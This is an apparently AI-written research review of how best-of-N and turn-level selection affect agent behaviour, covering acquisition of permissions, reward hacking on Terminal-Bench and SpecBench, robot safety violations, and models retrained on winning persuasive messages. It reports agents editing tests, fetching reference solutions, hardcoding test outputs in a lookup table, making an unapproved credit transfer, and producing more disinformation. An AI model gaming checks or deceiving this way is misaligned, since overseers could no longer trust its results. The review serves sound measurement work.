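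As with finished rollouts, a weak selector adds little. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly the same method with a small agent that passed 50.0% of attempts on a related set of terminal tasks. The pass rate rose to 51.0% when the agent's own model chose from eight candidates, and to 68.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol chose from eight. So even if an experiment with a weak selector found no rise in acquisition, a strong selector could still produce one. Kang and colleagues caution that their results concern task completion and do not establish that the chosen commands are safe.

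### The selector's pick against a random pick

Differences between the actions in selected and baseline rollouts would reflect both the selector's preferences and the situations the agent gets into. For example, an agent that has written its program by turn 5 will spend more of its remaining turns testing, however its actions are picked.

Bhandari and colleagues avoid this by comparing each pick with the other candidates on the same list. Suppose that two of eight candidates install a package. A uniform random pick would install one with probability 25%. If the selector takes one of the two, that turn contributes 100 − 25 = +75 percentage points to its measured preference for installing. If it takes any of the other six, the turn contributes −25. The preference is the average over all turns of

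*x*(pick) − [*x*(1) + … + *x*(N)] / N

where *x* is 1 for a candidate that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that does not. A selector that ignores the behaviour, and everything correlated with it, will average about zero.

All the candidates come from the same model in the same situation, so the difficulty of the task, the agent's history and the model's habits affect both terms equally. The remaining difference between them comes from the selector. A random pick among independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw, so the second term estimates what the base policy would have done at that moment.

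The same comparison would work for acquisition. At N = 8, every turn yields eight proposals, and an experimenter can label all of them, including the seven that never run. However, an unexecuted proposal shows only what the agent would have tried, and a command to open a password file, for example, may fail because the file doesn't exist.

This comparison cannot detect one kind of drift. Suppose the selector's early picks lead the agent to need administrator rights ten turns later. All eight candidates may then ask for them, so the selector's measured preference at that turn is zero. The agent still ends up with rights that the base policy might never have sought. Only a comparison of whole rollouts would show this.

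### What the selectors favoured

A program sorted the candidates into eight overlapping categories by matching patterns in their commands. Both selectors picked candidates that edit files, run tests or install packages more often than a random pick would have. They passed over candidates that only read or inspect files, and those with empty or malformed tool calls.

Installing packages is the favoured behaviour closest to acquisition, because it gives the agent software it did not have. But many tasks need extra software, and the labels do not separate necessary installations from the rest. The sorting program also ignores `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, so an installation gets the same label with or without those rights. It puts changes to file permissions in a broad "file operations" category with copying and moving. Anyone with the recorded candidates could relabel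 them more finely without running the agents again.

The selectors also favoured longer commands that chain several operations together. A candidate gets a label if any of its commands fits, so a longer candidate is more likely to contain an edit, a test or an installation, and less likely to consist only of reading. The selectors may therefore have picked more editing and testing partly because they favoured longer commands. This would also lead them to pick more permission changes, even if permissions had no effect on their choices. Comparing candidates of similar length would help separate the effect of length from the effect of the type of action.

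In one attempt, the preference for getting things done led Kimi-K3 to pick an action that broke an instruction. The task was to merge three data sources and label each value in a report with names such as "source_a". Five of the eight candidates wrote a script with the right names but did not run it. Kimi-K3 picked one that wrote and ran a script with the wrong names, and the attempt failed. Without selection, the agent had passed this task four times out of four. In another task, Kimi-K3 enforced a stated limit by rejecting a candidate that would have put 31 items in a directory limited to 30. Three of the four baseline attempts broke that limit.

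Both requirements were in the task description, which was available to the selector. But in *Instrumental Choices*, a selector given only the transcript would lack many of the rules unless the agent had already opened the documents that contain them.

### Ratings of whole rollouts

Bhandari and colleagues also had an AI judge read complete rollouts and look for 28 kinds of bad behaviour. They chose 36 tasks that K2-Horizon had failed at least once without selection. For each task and each agent, the judge read one baseline rollout and one from each of the four settings that used selection, 360 in all. It read every rollout twice, and the reported figures average the two readings.

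Three of the 28 ratings relate to acquisition. "Risky actions" covers taking risky steps without explicit approval, and "scope creep" covers adding functions that nobody requested. "Unchecked overwrites" covers bypassing protections, but also overwriting or deleting data without checking.

| Rating | Agent | Baseline | Change at N = 4 (points) | Change at N = 8 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky actions | K2-Horizon | 3% | +1 | +1 |
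| Risky actions | Qwen3.6 | 10% | −7 | −7 |
| Scope creep | K2-Horizon | 1% | +1 | −1 |
| Scope creep | Qwen3.6 | 1% | +1 | 0 |
| Unchecked overwrites | K2-Horizon | 6% | −2 | −1 |
| Unchecked overwrites | Qwen3.6 | 11% | −1 | −8 |

Each baseline figure comes from 36 rollouts, so 3% is one rollout. A figure of 1% means the judge flagged one rollout on one of its two readings. Each selected figure pools both selectors and comes from 72 rollouts. K2-Horizon's increase in risky actions is therefore from one rollout in 36 to about three in 72. None of the changes in the table is statistically significant, including Qwen3.6's drop in risky actions.

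The significance test is unreliable for behaviours this rare. It is a bootstrap, which redraws the tasks at random thousands of times to see how much the result varies. If the baseline contains no cases, every redrawn baseline also contains none, so the test assumes the true rate is exactly zero. For example, K2-Horizon's rating for misunderstanding the user's goal rose from 0% to 3% at N = 8, which the test marks as significant. Acquisition will often have a baseline count of zero too, and a bootstrap would then overstate the evidence for small increases.

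The ratings show that selection made the rollouts tidier in general. The share with repeated failing actions fell by 14 to 18 percentage points, and even failed rollouts had fewer flagged behaviours. But none of the 28 ratings specifically covers an agent taking unnecessary permissions, or keeping an account open or a process running after its work is done.

### Reward hacking among attempts that passed

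A selector that rewards apparent progress might favour reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the intended work, for example by editing the tests or copying a published solution. Bhandari and colleagues checked for this with a method from Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. An AI agent examined each passing attempt alongside the task's tests and reference solution, and could search the files before reaching a verdict.

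| Setting | Passing attempts | Reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 430 | 4 | 0.9% |
| N = 4 | 931 | 9 | 1.0% |
| N = 8 | 939 | 4 | 0.4% |
| N = 4 and N = 8 together | 1,870 | 13 | 0.7% |

The check showed no sign of an increase, but with so few cases it could have missed a substantial one. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same model family as one of the selectors, so the two could miss the same things.

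In 13 of the 17 cases, the agent exploited the task's environment or its tests. In three of these, it restored a corrected file from the project's version history. In three others, it made a program exit early, before reaching the code that crashed. Only four cases involved answers from outside, even though Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes solutions on the internet as the most common loophole.

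In one of those four, a selector steered an agent towards forbidden material. At turn 21 of an ambiguous task, the selector picked a candidate that tried to reach the benchmark's own code repository, on the reasoning that the source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it kept picking candidates that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it confirms that a selector told only to look for progress can favour a shortcut several turns in a row.

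Checking only the attempts that passed is itself a form of selection. The rate of 4 in 430 is roughly what a pass/fail selector would produce from finished rollouts at large N. It isn't the base rate, which would have to include failed attempts. The comparison is therefore between attempts that only the tests selected and attempts that both a turn-level selector and the tests selected.

Reporting hacks as a share of passing attempts can hide drift. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 attempts pass and 10 of those passes are hacks, a share of 2.0%. If selection adds 100 honest passes and no hacks, the share falls to 1.7%, although the agent cheats just as often. Dividing by all attempts removes this effect, and Artificial Analysis does this in its published rates. Calculated this way, Bhandari and colleagues' rates are 0.56% without selection and 0.46% with it, so an increase in honest passes does not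 explain their result.

Nobody examined the failed attempts, and dividing by all attempts does not fix that. An agent that edited the tests and still failed does not appear in either count, so selection could have made such attempts more common without changing any number in the table. Under the rules, an agent is also excused if it searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task honestly.

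These choices make sense for a leaderboard, which only has to cancel unearned scores, but they leave out too much to measure acquisition. An agent that made itself administrator and then failed the task has still acquired privileges, so a test of drift would need to examine every attempt.

Artificial Analysis has since moved to Terminal-Bench 4.1, which runs the agent's code as an untrusted user during grading. This makes cheating harder and scores more trustworthy, but repeating the study on this version might yield even fewer cases to compare.

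### When the selector is the test score

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found much more reward hacking when agents worked for longer to pass a set of visible tests. Each of the 30 tasks is to build a whole system, such as a database or a compiler. The agent can see tests that exercise one feature at a time, while hidden tests use the same features in combination. The "reward hacking gap" is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

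Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of the outer program that directs the agent's work. AIDE grows a tree of candidate programs and keeps developing the most promising. Autoresearch repeatedly revises one program and keeps the best version so far. Linear also repeatedly revises one program, but returns the last version.

More steps did not reliably close the gap. It grew late in the search under AIDE and Linear, and stayed flatter under Autoresearch. Linear does not choose among candidates, so revising a program against visible tests can widen the gap without best-of-N selection. The outer program that gave the largest gap was Autoresearch with the Codex agent and AIDE with OpenCode.

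The paper's most striking trend, a rise from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, comes from an earlier study reprinted in an appendix, not from these 30 tasks. In that study, agents sped up small programs for graphics processors. The study's abstract calls the figure the percentage of reward hacking, but its results section describes it as the gap between success on the measure the agent could see and success in realistic use.

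One SpecBench run does show the effect of selection. Codex wrote a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it used a compiler already on the machine to work out the expected outputs for the visible test programs, and stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it because of its higher visible score.

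These results are compatible with the low counts on Terminal-Bench because the two studies measure different things. Zhao and colleagues count any shortfall on the hidden tests. Most of that shortfall came from programs whose features worked separately but not together, and deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. The selectors also had different information. AIDE ranks programs by the visible test score, so it favours anything that raises it. Kimi-K3 and Deepseek-v4.1-Flash judged each command by whether it looked like progress, and had no scores from the final tests. Acquisition would probably also rise most where the selector's score directly rewards what the extra access makes possible.

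### Rates per turn and per rollout

Selection also made the rollouts much shorter. When Kimi-K3 chose among eight candidates, K2-Horizon's average rollout fell from 69.5 turns to 33.9. A rate per turn can therefore rise while the rate per rollout falls.

Suppose the unselected agent takes an unneeded permission on one turn in a thousand, or about 7.0 times in a hundred rollouts. If selection raises the rate per turn by 50%, a hundred of the shorter rollouts contain only 5.1 such acts, a fall of 27%. The number per rollout would rise only if the rate per turn rose by more than a factor of 2.05.

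The rate per turn can also mislead in the other direction. If selection removed 35.6 turns of harmless reading and changed nothing else, an agent that took one unneeded permission per rollout would still take one. But its rate per turn would double, from 1.4% to 2.9%, because each rollout would have fewer turns.

The number per rollout matters more to somebody who gives an agent a job, because it measures how much the agent acquires while doing it. The rate per turn is closer to a measure of the agent's tendencies, but a fair comparison requires keeping the situation the same, as in the comparison with a random pick.

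Shorter rollouts may also contain fewer situations that lead to acquisition. Agents in *Instrumental Choices* usually took a shortcut only after trying the official route, so a selector that gets an agent past obstacles quickly could reduce how often it looks for one. Acquisition per rollout could then fall even if the selector picked the acquisitive candidate whenever there was one.

### How selection compounds over turns

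Turn-level selection can also move an agent much further from its base policy than a single choice among finished rollouts. For a single choice with N = 8, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Beirami and colleagues prove that when selection happens repeatedly within an output, the bound is this figure multiplied by the expected number of choices. Over 33.9 turns, the bound is about 41 nats.

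Making an outcome certain when its base probability is *q* requires a divergence of log(1/*q*). A divergence of 1.2 nats is enough for an outcome that already occurs 30% of the time, while 41 nats would be enough for one with a probability of about two in a billion billion.

Rollouts are shorter with a larger N, which partly offsets the increase in the total bound. With four candidates, the bound is 0.64 nats per turn and K2-Horizon's rollouts average 41.0 turns under Kimi-K3, for a total of about 26 nats. Going to eight candidates nearly doubles the bound per turn but raises the total by only a little over half.

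These bounds are maximums, and there is no evident reason the study's selectors would use the whole budget on acquisition. In the earlier example, where an agent must find a credential and then use it, turn-level selection already exceeded the cap for selecting among finished rollouts. Its relative advantage grows with the number of steps. The table compares the most any selector could achieve with eight candidates, assuming that the base policy takes each necessary step with probability 20% and that missing one ends the attempt.

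| Steps needed | Base policy | Best-of-8 on finished rollouts | Best-of-8 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 4% | 28% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 40% |

Selecting among finished rollouts and selecting each action are equivalent when a rollout has only one step. When it has five, the finished rollouts will rarely include an acquiring one to choose, but selecting at every step can produce one by combining actions that are each fairly common.

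Kang and colleagues provide some evidence of how far this happens in practice, though they measured success rather than acquisition. On 23 difficult programming tasks, their small agent succeeded in 1 of 69 runs (1.45%). Choosing among eight candidates at every turn raised this to 4 of 69 (5.80%), or to 5 of 69 (7.25%) with a selector trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements. If every run had the same 1.45% chance of success, a perfect choice among eight finished rollouts would succeed 11% of the time. Even the highest measured rate is below that, so real selectors can fall far short of what compounding allows.

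## Imitation-trained robots steered by best-of-N

Nobody knew in advance which mistakes the selectors on Terminal-Bench would make, or how often. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced the selector's errors deliberately. They had a robot policy that had learned largely from demonstrations propose up to 75 movements at a time, and used a simulator containing those errors to pick one. They could then use an accurate simulator to check how good each pick really was.

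Their study, from November 2026, counts safety violations, such as touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand, rather than acquisition. The design also suits a test of acquisition because both cases involve an unwanted behaviour that the base policy sometimes shows, a selector that may miss it, and a score that also rewards completing the task.

### The policy and the tasks

The policy, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Khattar and colleagues used a version trained for the benchmark of simulated household tasks from *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). This version was trained by behaviour cloning, which means it learned to reproduce demonstrated movements. A motion planner generated the 19,664 demonstrations from a few positions set by people. People then screened the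 demonstrations, none of which contains a collision.

Without selection, the policy still violated a constraint in 10.3% of episodes. It can't have copied these violations from the benchmark's demonstrations, so many of them probably happened because it imitated the demonstrations imperfectly. Cui and colleagues also kept the hardest third of the tasks out of the training data. An agent trained only on rollouts free of acquisition could likewise show some acquisition even without selection, particularly on unfamiliar tasks.

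The 60 cases come from four groups of tasks: grasping objects by a safe part, working with a person, avoiding clutter on a table, and moving around a hand that holds something. Each group has five tasks at each of three difficulty levels. Repeating each case ten times gives 600 episodes per setting.

An episode lasts up to 200 control steps. Every five steps, the policy proposes N short sequences of movements, with N set to 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75. The simulator predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score. This is turn-level selection, with up to 40 choices in an episode.

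### The scoring rule and its errors

Each candidate's score is

*R* = 0.5*S* + 0.5*T*

where *S* measures safety and *T* measures progress on the task. If the simulator predicts *v* violations over the next five steps, *S* is −*v*/5, with a minimum of −1. *T* runs from −1 to 1 and rises when the gripper approaches the object, grasps it, lifts it or carries it towards its goal.

One predicted violation therefore lowers *R* by 0.1, while a new grasp raises it by 0.2. All else equal, a candidate that grasps the object and breaks a constraint for one step scores higher than one that does neither.

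Khattar and colleagues tested three kinds of error in this selector, which they call the verifier. One adds random noise to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The other two change the simulated physics so the arm responds too weakly or too strongly to its commands. The errors affect only the scores, because the chosen movements run in the accurate simulator.

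As a control, a "perfect verifier" applies the same scoring rule to accurate predictions. Any harm that also appears with this verifier cannot come from prediction errors. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found such harm in a simulated hopping robot. Harder search lowered its true return from 575 to 396 even when the planner used the true reward, because the planner evaluated only 20 steps ahead and the robot often fell over later. The perfect verifier in Khattar and colleagues' study also has a short horizon, of only five steps.

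### All 60 cases together

Violations fell from 10.3% of episodes at N = 1 to 9.1% at N = 75 with the imperfect verifiers, and to 4.5% with the perfect one.

| Selection | Completed safely | Any violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| N = 75, noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| N = 75, arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| N = 75, arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |
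| N = 75, the three errors pooled | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| N = 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Overall, selection with a faulty verifier did not make the robot less safe. Its enrichment factor for violations was 0.88, compared with 0.44 for the perfect verifier. The verifier's errors eliminated about four-fifths of the safety improvement that selection achieved with a perfect verifier.

If the episodes are treated as independent, the fall from 10.3% to 9.1% could easily be chance (p is about 0.4), but the gap between 9.1% and 4.5% is unlikely to be (p is below 0.001). Without the perfect verifier, researchers would have seen almost no change and missed this gap. In a test of drift, the equivalent control is a selector that detects and penalises every acquisition. It would show how low the acquisition rate could go with the same base policy.

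### Tasks where more candidates made things worse

Some tasks went the other way. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, to illustrate the effect.

| Task or group | Error | N | Completed safely | Any violation | Episodes per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with a person, hardest level | Arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
| Avoiding obstacles, easiest level | Arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |
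| Placing a banana | Arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |
| Handing over a soda can | Noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
| Placing a frying pan | Noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 10 |

In the banana task, which looks the most alarming, the robot finished the job in every episode, but the share of episodes with a violation doubled from 4 in 10 to 8 in 10. That difference has a p-value of about 0.17, even before allowing for how the example was picked. With 60 cases, three kinds of error and six values of N, chance could easily produce a few changes of this size.

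Repeating the experiment made the results only a little clearer. With 18 repetitions per case, violations in the hardest tasks with a person rose from 13% to 20% (from about 12 of 90 episodes to 18), which could still be due to chance. The reversal in the obstacle group became weaker.

In the frying pan task, as N rose from 5 to 75, the average predicted score of the chosen movements increased from 0.119 to 0.196, while their accurate score slipped from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never finished the task, although it succeeded every time with the perfect verifier. So the extra candidates raised only the predicted score. The two groups in the table fit this pattern less neatly, because their predicted scores also fell between N = 30 and N = 75.

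### Accepted and missed unsafe choices

The verifier can pick an unsafe movement for two reasons. In an accepted unsafe choice, it predicts the violation but picks the movement anyway because the progress outweighs the penalty. Even a perfect verifier can do this. In a missed unsafe choice, it fails to predict the violation. Khattar and colleagues treat only missed unsafe choices as reward hacking.

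To isolate unsafe movements that the verifier missed, the study used a rule called safety-first selection. The rule discards every candidate with a predicted violation, then picks the remaining candidate with the most predicted progress. Any unsafe movement it picks must therefore be one the verifier failed to flag.

They applied this rule to decisions saved from the episodes with noisy positions and N = 75, using the 40 cases from the two easier levels. They had run all 75 candidates for each decision in the accurate simulator, so they could work out what the rule would have picked from the first 5, the first 10, and so on. Missed unsafe choices rose from 95 decisions at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

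This replay holds the situation fixed, as the comparison with a random pick on Terminal-Bench does, and changes only the number of candidates considered. It is therefore stronger evidence than the reversals.

The comparison still has a flaw, because the counts for N = 5 and N = 75 cover different decisions. At 268 decisions, none of the first five candidates looked safe, so the rule picked nothing and Khattar and colleagues left those decisions out of the count for N = 5. At N = 75 there was always a safe-looking candidate, so the count includes them. These decisions were probably difficult, and they may account for part of the rise. To account for all 66 extra cases, about a quarter of the 268 would have to end in a missed unsafe choice, compared with roughly 1% of decisions overall. Counting only the decisions where the first five candidates included a safe-looking one would show how much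 of the rise remains without them.

Missed choices also increased with N under the other two errors, from 17 to 50 when the arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. Those counts come from separate episodes at each N, so the comparison is less controlled than in the replay.

The overall violation rate can fall slightly even as missed choices increase. A larger pool more often contains an alternative to a movement that the verifier flags as unsafe, so violations of the kind it flags should become rarer. But a larger pool also contains more movements that look safe and productive to the verifier but are not, and no rule that relies only on the verifier's predictions can filter those out.

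### The same distinction for acquisition

An AI judge might notice that an agent made itself administrator, deduct a few points, and still rank the rollout first because it finished the job fastest. That would be an accepted acquisition. A missed acquisition goes undetected, so it never affects the score. Wahi mentions a verifier that checks visible tests but not resource use, which would miss every acquisition of resources. A judge that read only the final message would probably also miss Gemini 3 Flash's unapproved credit transfer.

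A developer can reduce accepted acquisitions by increasing the penalty or by discarding any rollout in which the selector detects one. Neither helps with missed acquisitions, which require a better detector. A test of drift should therefore record what the selector detected in each chosen rollout and independently check what the agent took. If selection raises the acquisition rate, comparing the two records will show whether the selector accepted the acquisitions or missed them.

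Replaying saved candidates would also help with coding agents. An experimenter who saves a snapshot of the agent's environment can run every candidate, including those the selector rejected, from the same starting point, as Khattar and colleagues did with the robot. This won't work for commands that affect outside services, because restoring the snapshot doesn't undo their effects.

Selection by task progress could favour acquisition more strongly than it favoured violations here. A collision seldom helps a robot finish its task, although cutting a corner near an obstacle might. Extra permissions are often useful to an agent, and in the blocked jobs of *Instrumental Choices* the shortcut was the only way to finish.

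### Softer selection and different weights

Best-of-N is subject to the winner's curse, which economists know from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the highest-scoring candidate's score is likewise often too high, and that this becomes more likely as N grows.

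Soft best-of-N reduces the problem by choosing at random, with better odds for higher scores. Khattar and colleagues picked candidate *i* with probability proportional to

exp(β*R*ᵢ/σ)

where σ is the typical spread of scores among the candidates. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, which is the same as no selection. As β grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The table compares ordinary selection at N = 75 with the soft setting that they highlight for each error.

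| Error | Best-of-75: safe completion | Best-of-75: violations | β | Soft: safe completion | Soft: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% | 16 | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% | 8 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 2 | 45.8% | 8.2% |

The gains are modest. None of the three falls in violations is statistically significant by itself, and the best β differs between errors. Khattar and colleagues also compared the settings on the same episodes they report results for, which makes the best settings look slightly better than they are. Soft selection is also useful for testing drift, because raising β while keeping N fixed makes selection stronger without generating more candidates.

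They also fitted the weights on safety and progress to give the highest accurate score on saved decisions. When the positions were noisy, the fitted weight on safety was zero. Safe completions rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. A developer who tunes a judge for overall performance could similarly remove its penalty for extra permissions if the judge detects them unreliably. When the arm responded too strongly, new weights cut violations from 6 to 2 in 50 episodes of the hardest tasks with a person, but violations rose overall when the arm responded too weakly.

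Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of candidates that look unlike the model's typical answers. On a set of school math problems, ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With this penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1%. The penalty might discourage acquisition that looks unusual, but it would do little about an agent that routinely uses administrator rights.

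### Why the curve can rise, fall or turn

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways that true quality can change as N grows. It can improve throughout, get worse throughout, get worse and then improve, or improve and then get worse. They call the last of these inference-time reward hacking, where true quality falls beyond some strength of selection while the score keeps rising.

The shape depends on where the behaviour occurs in the ranking by score. Let *a*(*u*) be the share of rollouts with acquisition at score percentile *u*, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. If there are no ties, the selected rate is

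∫₀¹ *a*(*u*) N*u*^(N−1) d*u*

As N increases, the factor N*u*^(N−1) puts more of the weight near *u* = 1. For example, suppose that acquisition occurs in 10% of rollouts between the 50th and 90th percentiles, in 10% of those above the 99th, and nowhere else. The agents between the 50th and 90th percentiles might use extra access to get round an obstacle, while the fastest might use it to skip a slow step.

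| N | Selected rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
| 16 | 3.3% |
| 64 | 4.8% |
| 256 | 9.2% |

An experimenter who compared N = 1 only with N = 16 would conclude that selection makes this agent less acquisitive. Comparing N = 1 with N = 4 or N = 256 instead would lead to the opposite conclusion. A test therefore needs several values of N, but the experimenter can use one pool of finished rollouts for every value up to the size of the pool.

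This curve turns twice. Khalaf and colleagues' claim that it can turn at most once for any bounded measure of quality is too strong. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the curve across N has no more turns than the curve of quality across score percentiles. A single turn is guaranteed only if quality turns just once across those percentiles. They also warn against extending a curve beyond the values of N that the data cover, because quality in the top 1% of scores has little effect on the curve until N approaches 100.

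Whether best-of-N selection makes a behavior more or less common depends on different properties of the scores at small and large N. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows this for correct and incorrect answers. Going from N = 1 to N = 2 helps if a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. At very large N, the effect depends on which kind of answer produces the most extreme scores. If extra permissions usually waste an agent's time but occasionally make it exceptionally fast, selection would reduce acquisition at small N and increase it at large N.

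Experiments have produced several of these shapes. In Bakshi and Bose's study, the planner started from an imitation-trained policy and searched for movements that a learned scorer rated highly. As the planner searched harder, true performance first rose and then fell for two walking robots, fell from the start for an arm opening a drawer or sliding a plate, and rose throughout for an arm opening a window. They separately tested best-of-N on the drawer and plate tasks. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, the picks did worse than a single unselected action on both tasks by N = 16. With 2,000 comparisons, they did better at every N.

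Testing the scorer on ordinary data did little to reveal its errors. One drawer scorer ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the movements the planner was choosing between. Similarly, a selector that detects acquisition well on a standard benchmark could do badly on the rollouts it has to rank, so an experimenter should measure its accuracy on those rollouts.

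Clear reversals seem to be uncommon for language models. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned scorer, with 32 answers per question. Only one showed a statistically clear rise and then fall in accuracy, which peaked at N = 2 and dropped 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were less accurate than average.

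## Models retrained on their own winning messages

Training on selected outputs changes the model itself, unlike the selectors on Terminal-Bench and in the robot simulator, which only changed which actions ran. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They retrained each model on the messages that a simulated audience preferred, then compared its writing before and after. The study measured deception and harmful content rather than acquisition, because the models had no tools or permissions. The same before-and-after comparison would also work for testing acquisition.

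### From two pitches to a training example

El and Zou used rejection fine-tuning, the same method as the rejection sampling fine-tuning described earlier for agents. In the sales market it works as follows:

1. The model reads a product description and writes two pitches, each after a passage of reasoning. Its instructions tell it to stay true to the description.
2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different short biographies, read both pitches and choose which product to buy.
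3. El and Zou keep the pitch with more votes, along with its reasoning, and discard the other.
4. After repeating this for 1,024 products, they train the model on the winners, adjusting its weights to make each winning text more probable.

The customers see the pitches but not the description, so they cannot check the pitches against it. If a false claim wins votes, it would usually be because the customers missed the error rather than because they noticed and accepted it.

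The other two markets work the same way. Voters compare statements written from candidates' biographies, and social media users compare posts written from news articles. Each market has another 1,024 items for testing. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small by current standards.

Retraining a model on its own winning messages is a very simple form of reinforcement learning. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that training only on valid outputs moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest.

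Training sets for agents can be much larger. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a coding agent attempted each task ten times. Training it on the 6,548 rollouts that passed the tests raised its success rate on SWE-Bench Verified from about 11% to 20%. *Marathoner* (2026) trained a small model on 40,820 successful rollouts by a larger one, Kimi K3. The larger model attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs. If it attempted each task once per program, filtering kept about 26% of the rollouts, which could make a behaviour up to 3.9 times as common in the training data as in the full set of rollouts.

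### Absolute and relative rates

GPT-4o read every test message and answered a set of yes-or-no questions that El and Zou call probes. The misrepresentation probe checks for unfair or deceptive sales practices. The populism probe checks for charged phrases such as "take back", and the unsafe encouragement probe for posts that glamorise dangerous or illegal acts. The two disinformation probes flag any number or statistic that is absent from the source, so a post that reports 80 deaths when the source gives 78 counts as disinformation.

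Nearly all the published rates are whole multiples of 1/1,024, which implies one message per test item. The table uses this to convert the rates into approximate counts. The *z* column gives each difference divided by its standard error, treating the messages as independent. Values above about 2 or below about −2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Model | Probe | Before | After | Messages | Relative change | *z* |
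|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Misrepresentation, sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 9 → 15 | +57% | 1.1 |
| Qwen | Populism, elections | 26.69% | 30.01% | 273 → 307 | +13% | 1.7 |
| Qwen | Disinformation, elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 58 → 71 | +22% | 1.2 |
| Qwen | Unsafe encouragement, social media | 1.60% | 1.69% | 16 → 17 | +6% | 0.2 |
| Qwen | Disinformation, social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 17 → 41 | +139% | 3.2 |
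| Llama | Misrepresentation, sales | 2.28% | 2.41% | 23 → 25 | +6% | 0.2 |
| Llama | Populism, elections | 23.02% | 24.45% | 236 → 250 | +6% | 0.8 |
| Llama | Disinformation, elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | 52 → 66 | +26% | 1.3 |
| Llama | Unsafe encouragement, social media | 0.98% | 1.24% | 10 → 13 | +27% | 0.6 |
| Llama | Disinformation, social media | 7.78% | 6.64% | 80 → 68 | −15% | −1.0 |

Qwen's 57% increase in misrepresentation comes from about five extra pitches in 1,024. The percentage is large because the behaviour is rare. The enrichment factor of 1.57 has a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 3.6, so the data are compatible with either a fall or a tripling. Qwen's populism rose by 13%, a smaller relative increase, but that amounted to 34 extra messages and was somewhat stronger evidence.

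The retrained Qwen won 50.08% of votes against the original, so its extra misrepresentation came with almost no improvement in selling. The retrained Llama won 56.26%, and its misrepresentation rate barely changed.

Only Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media clearly increased, and the increase remains significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Llama's rate on the same probe fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

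### Three readings of the same messages

El and Zou ran each probe three times and reported the spread between runs. GPT-4o flagged 11, 7 and 10 of Qwen's original sales pitches. Averaging the runs reduces the effect of the judge's inconsistency, but every run judges the same pitches. If that batch happened to contain unusually few misleading pitches, all three counts would reflect this.

The difference is clearest in Llama's rate of unsafe encouragement. The rate was 0.98% before training in all three runs, so the reported standard deviation is zero. But 0.98% is ten messages out of 1,024, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

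Treating the three readings as 3,072 independent messages would multiply every *z* in the table by √3, or about 1.73. Three more increases would then appear significant, one in Qwen's populism and two in both models' disinformation in elections. To get more independent data, an experimenter would need new messages, preferably about new items.

The *z* of 3.2 indicates that this retrained copy of Qwen differs from the original. Only repeated training runs can establish whether the training method usually produces such a copy.

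### A second audience

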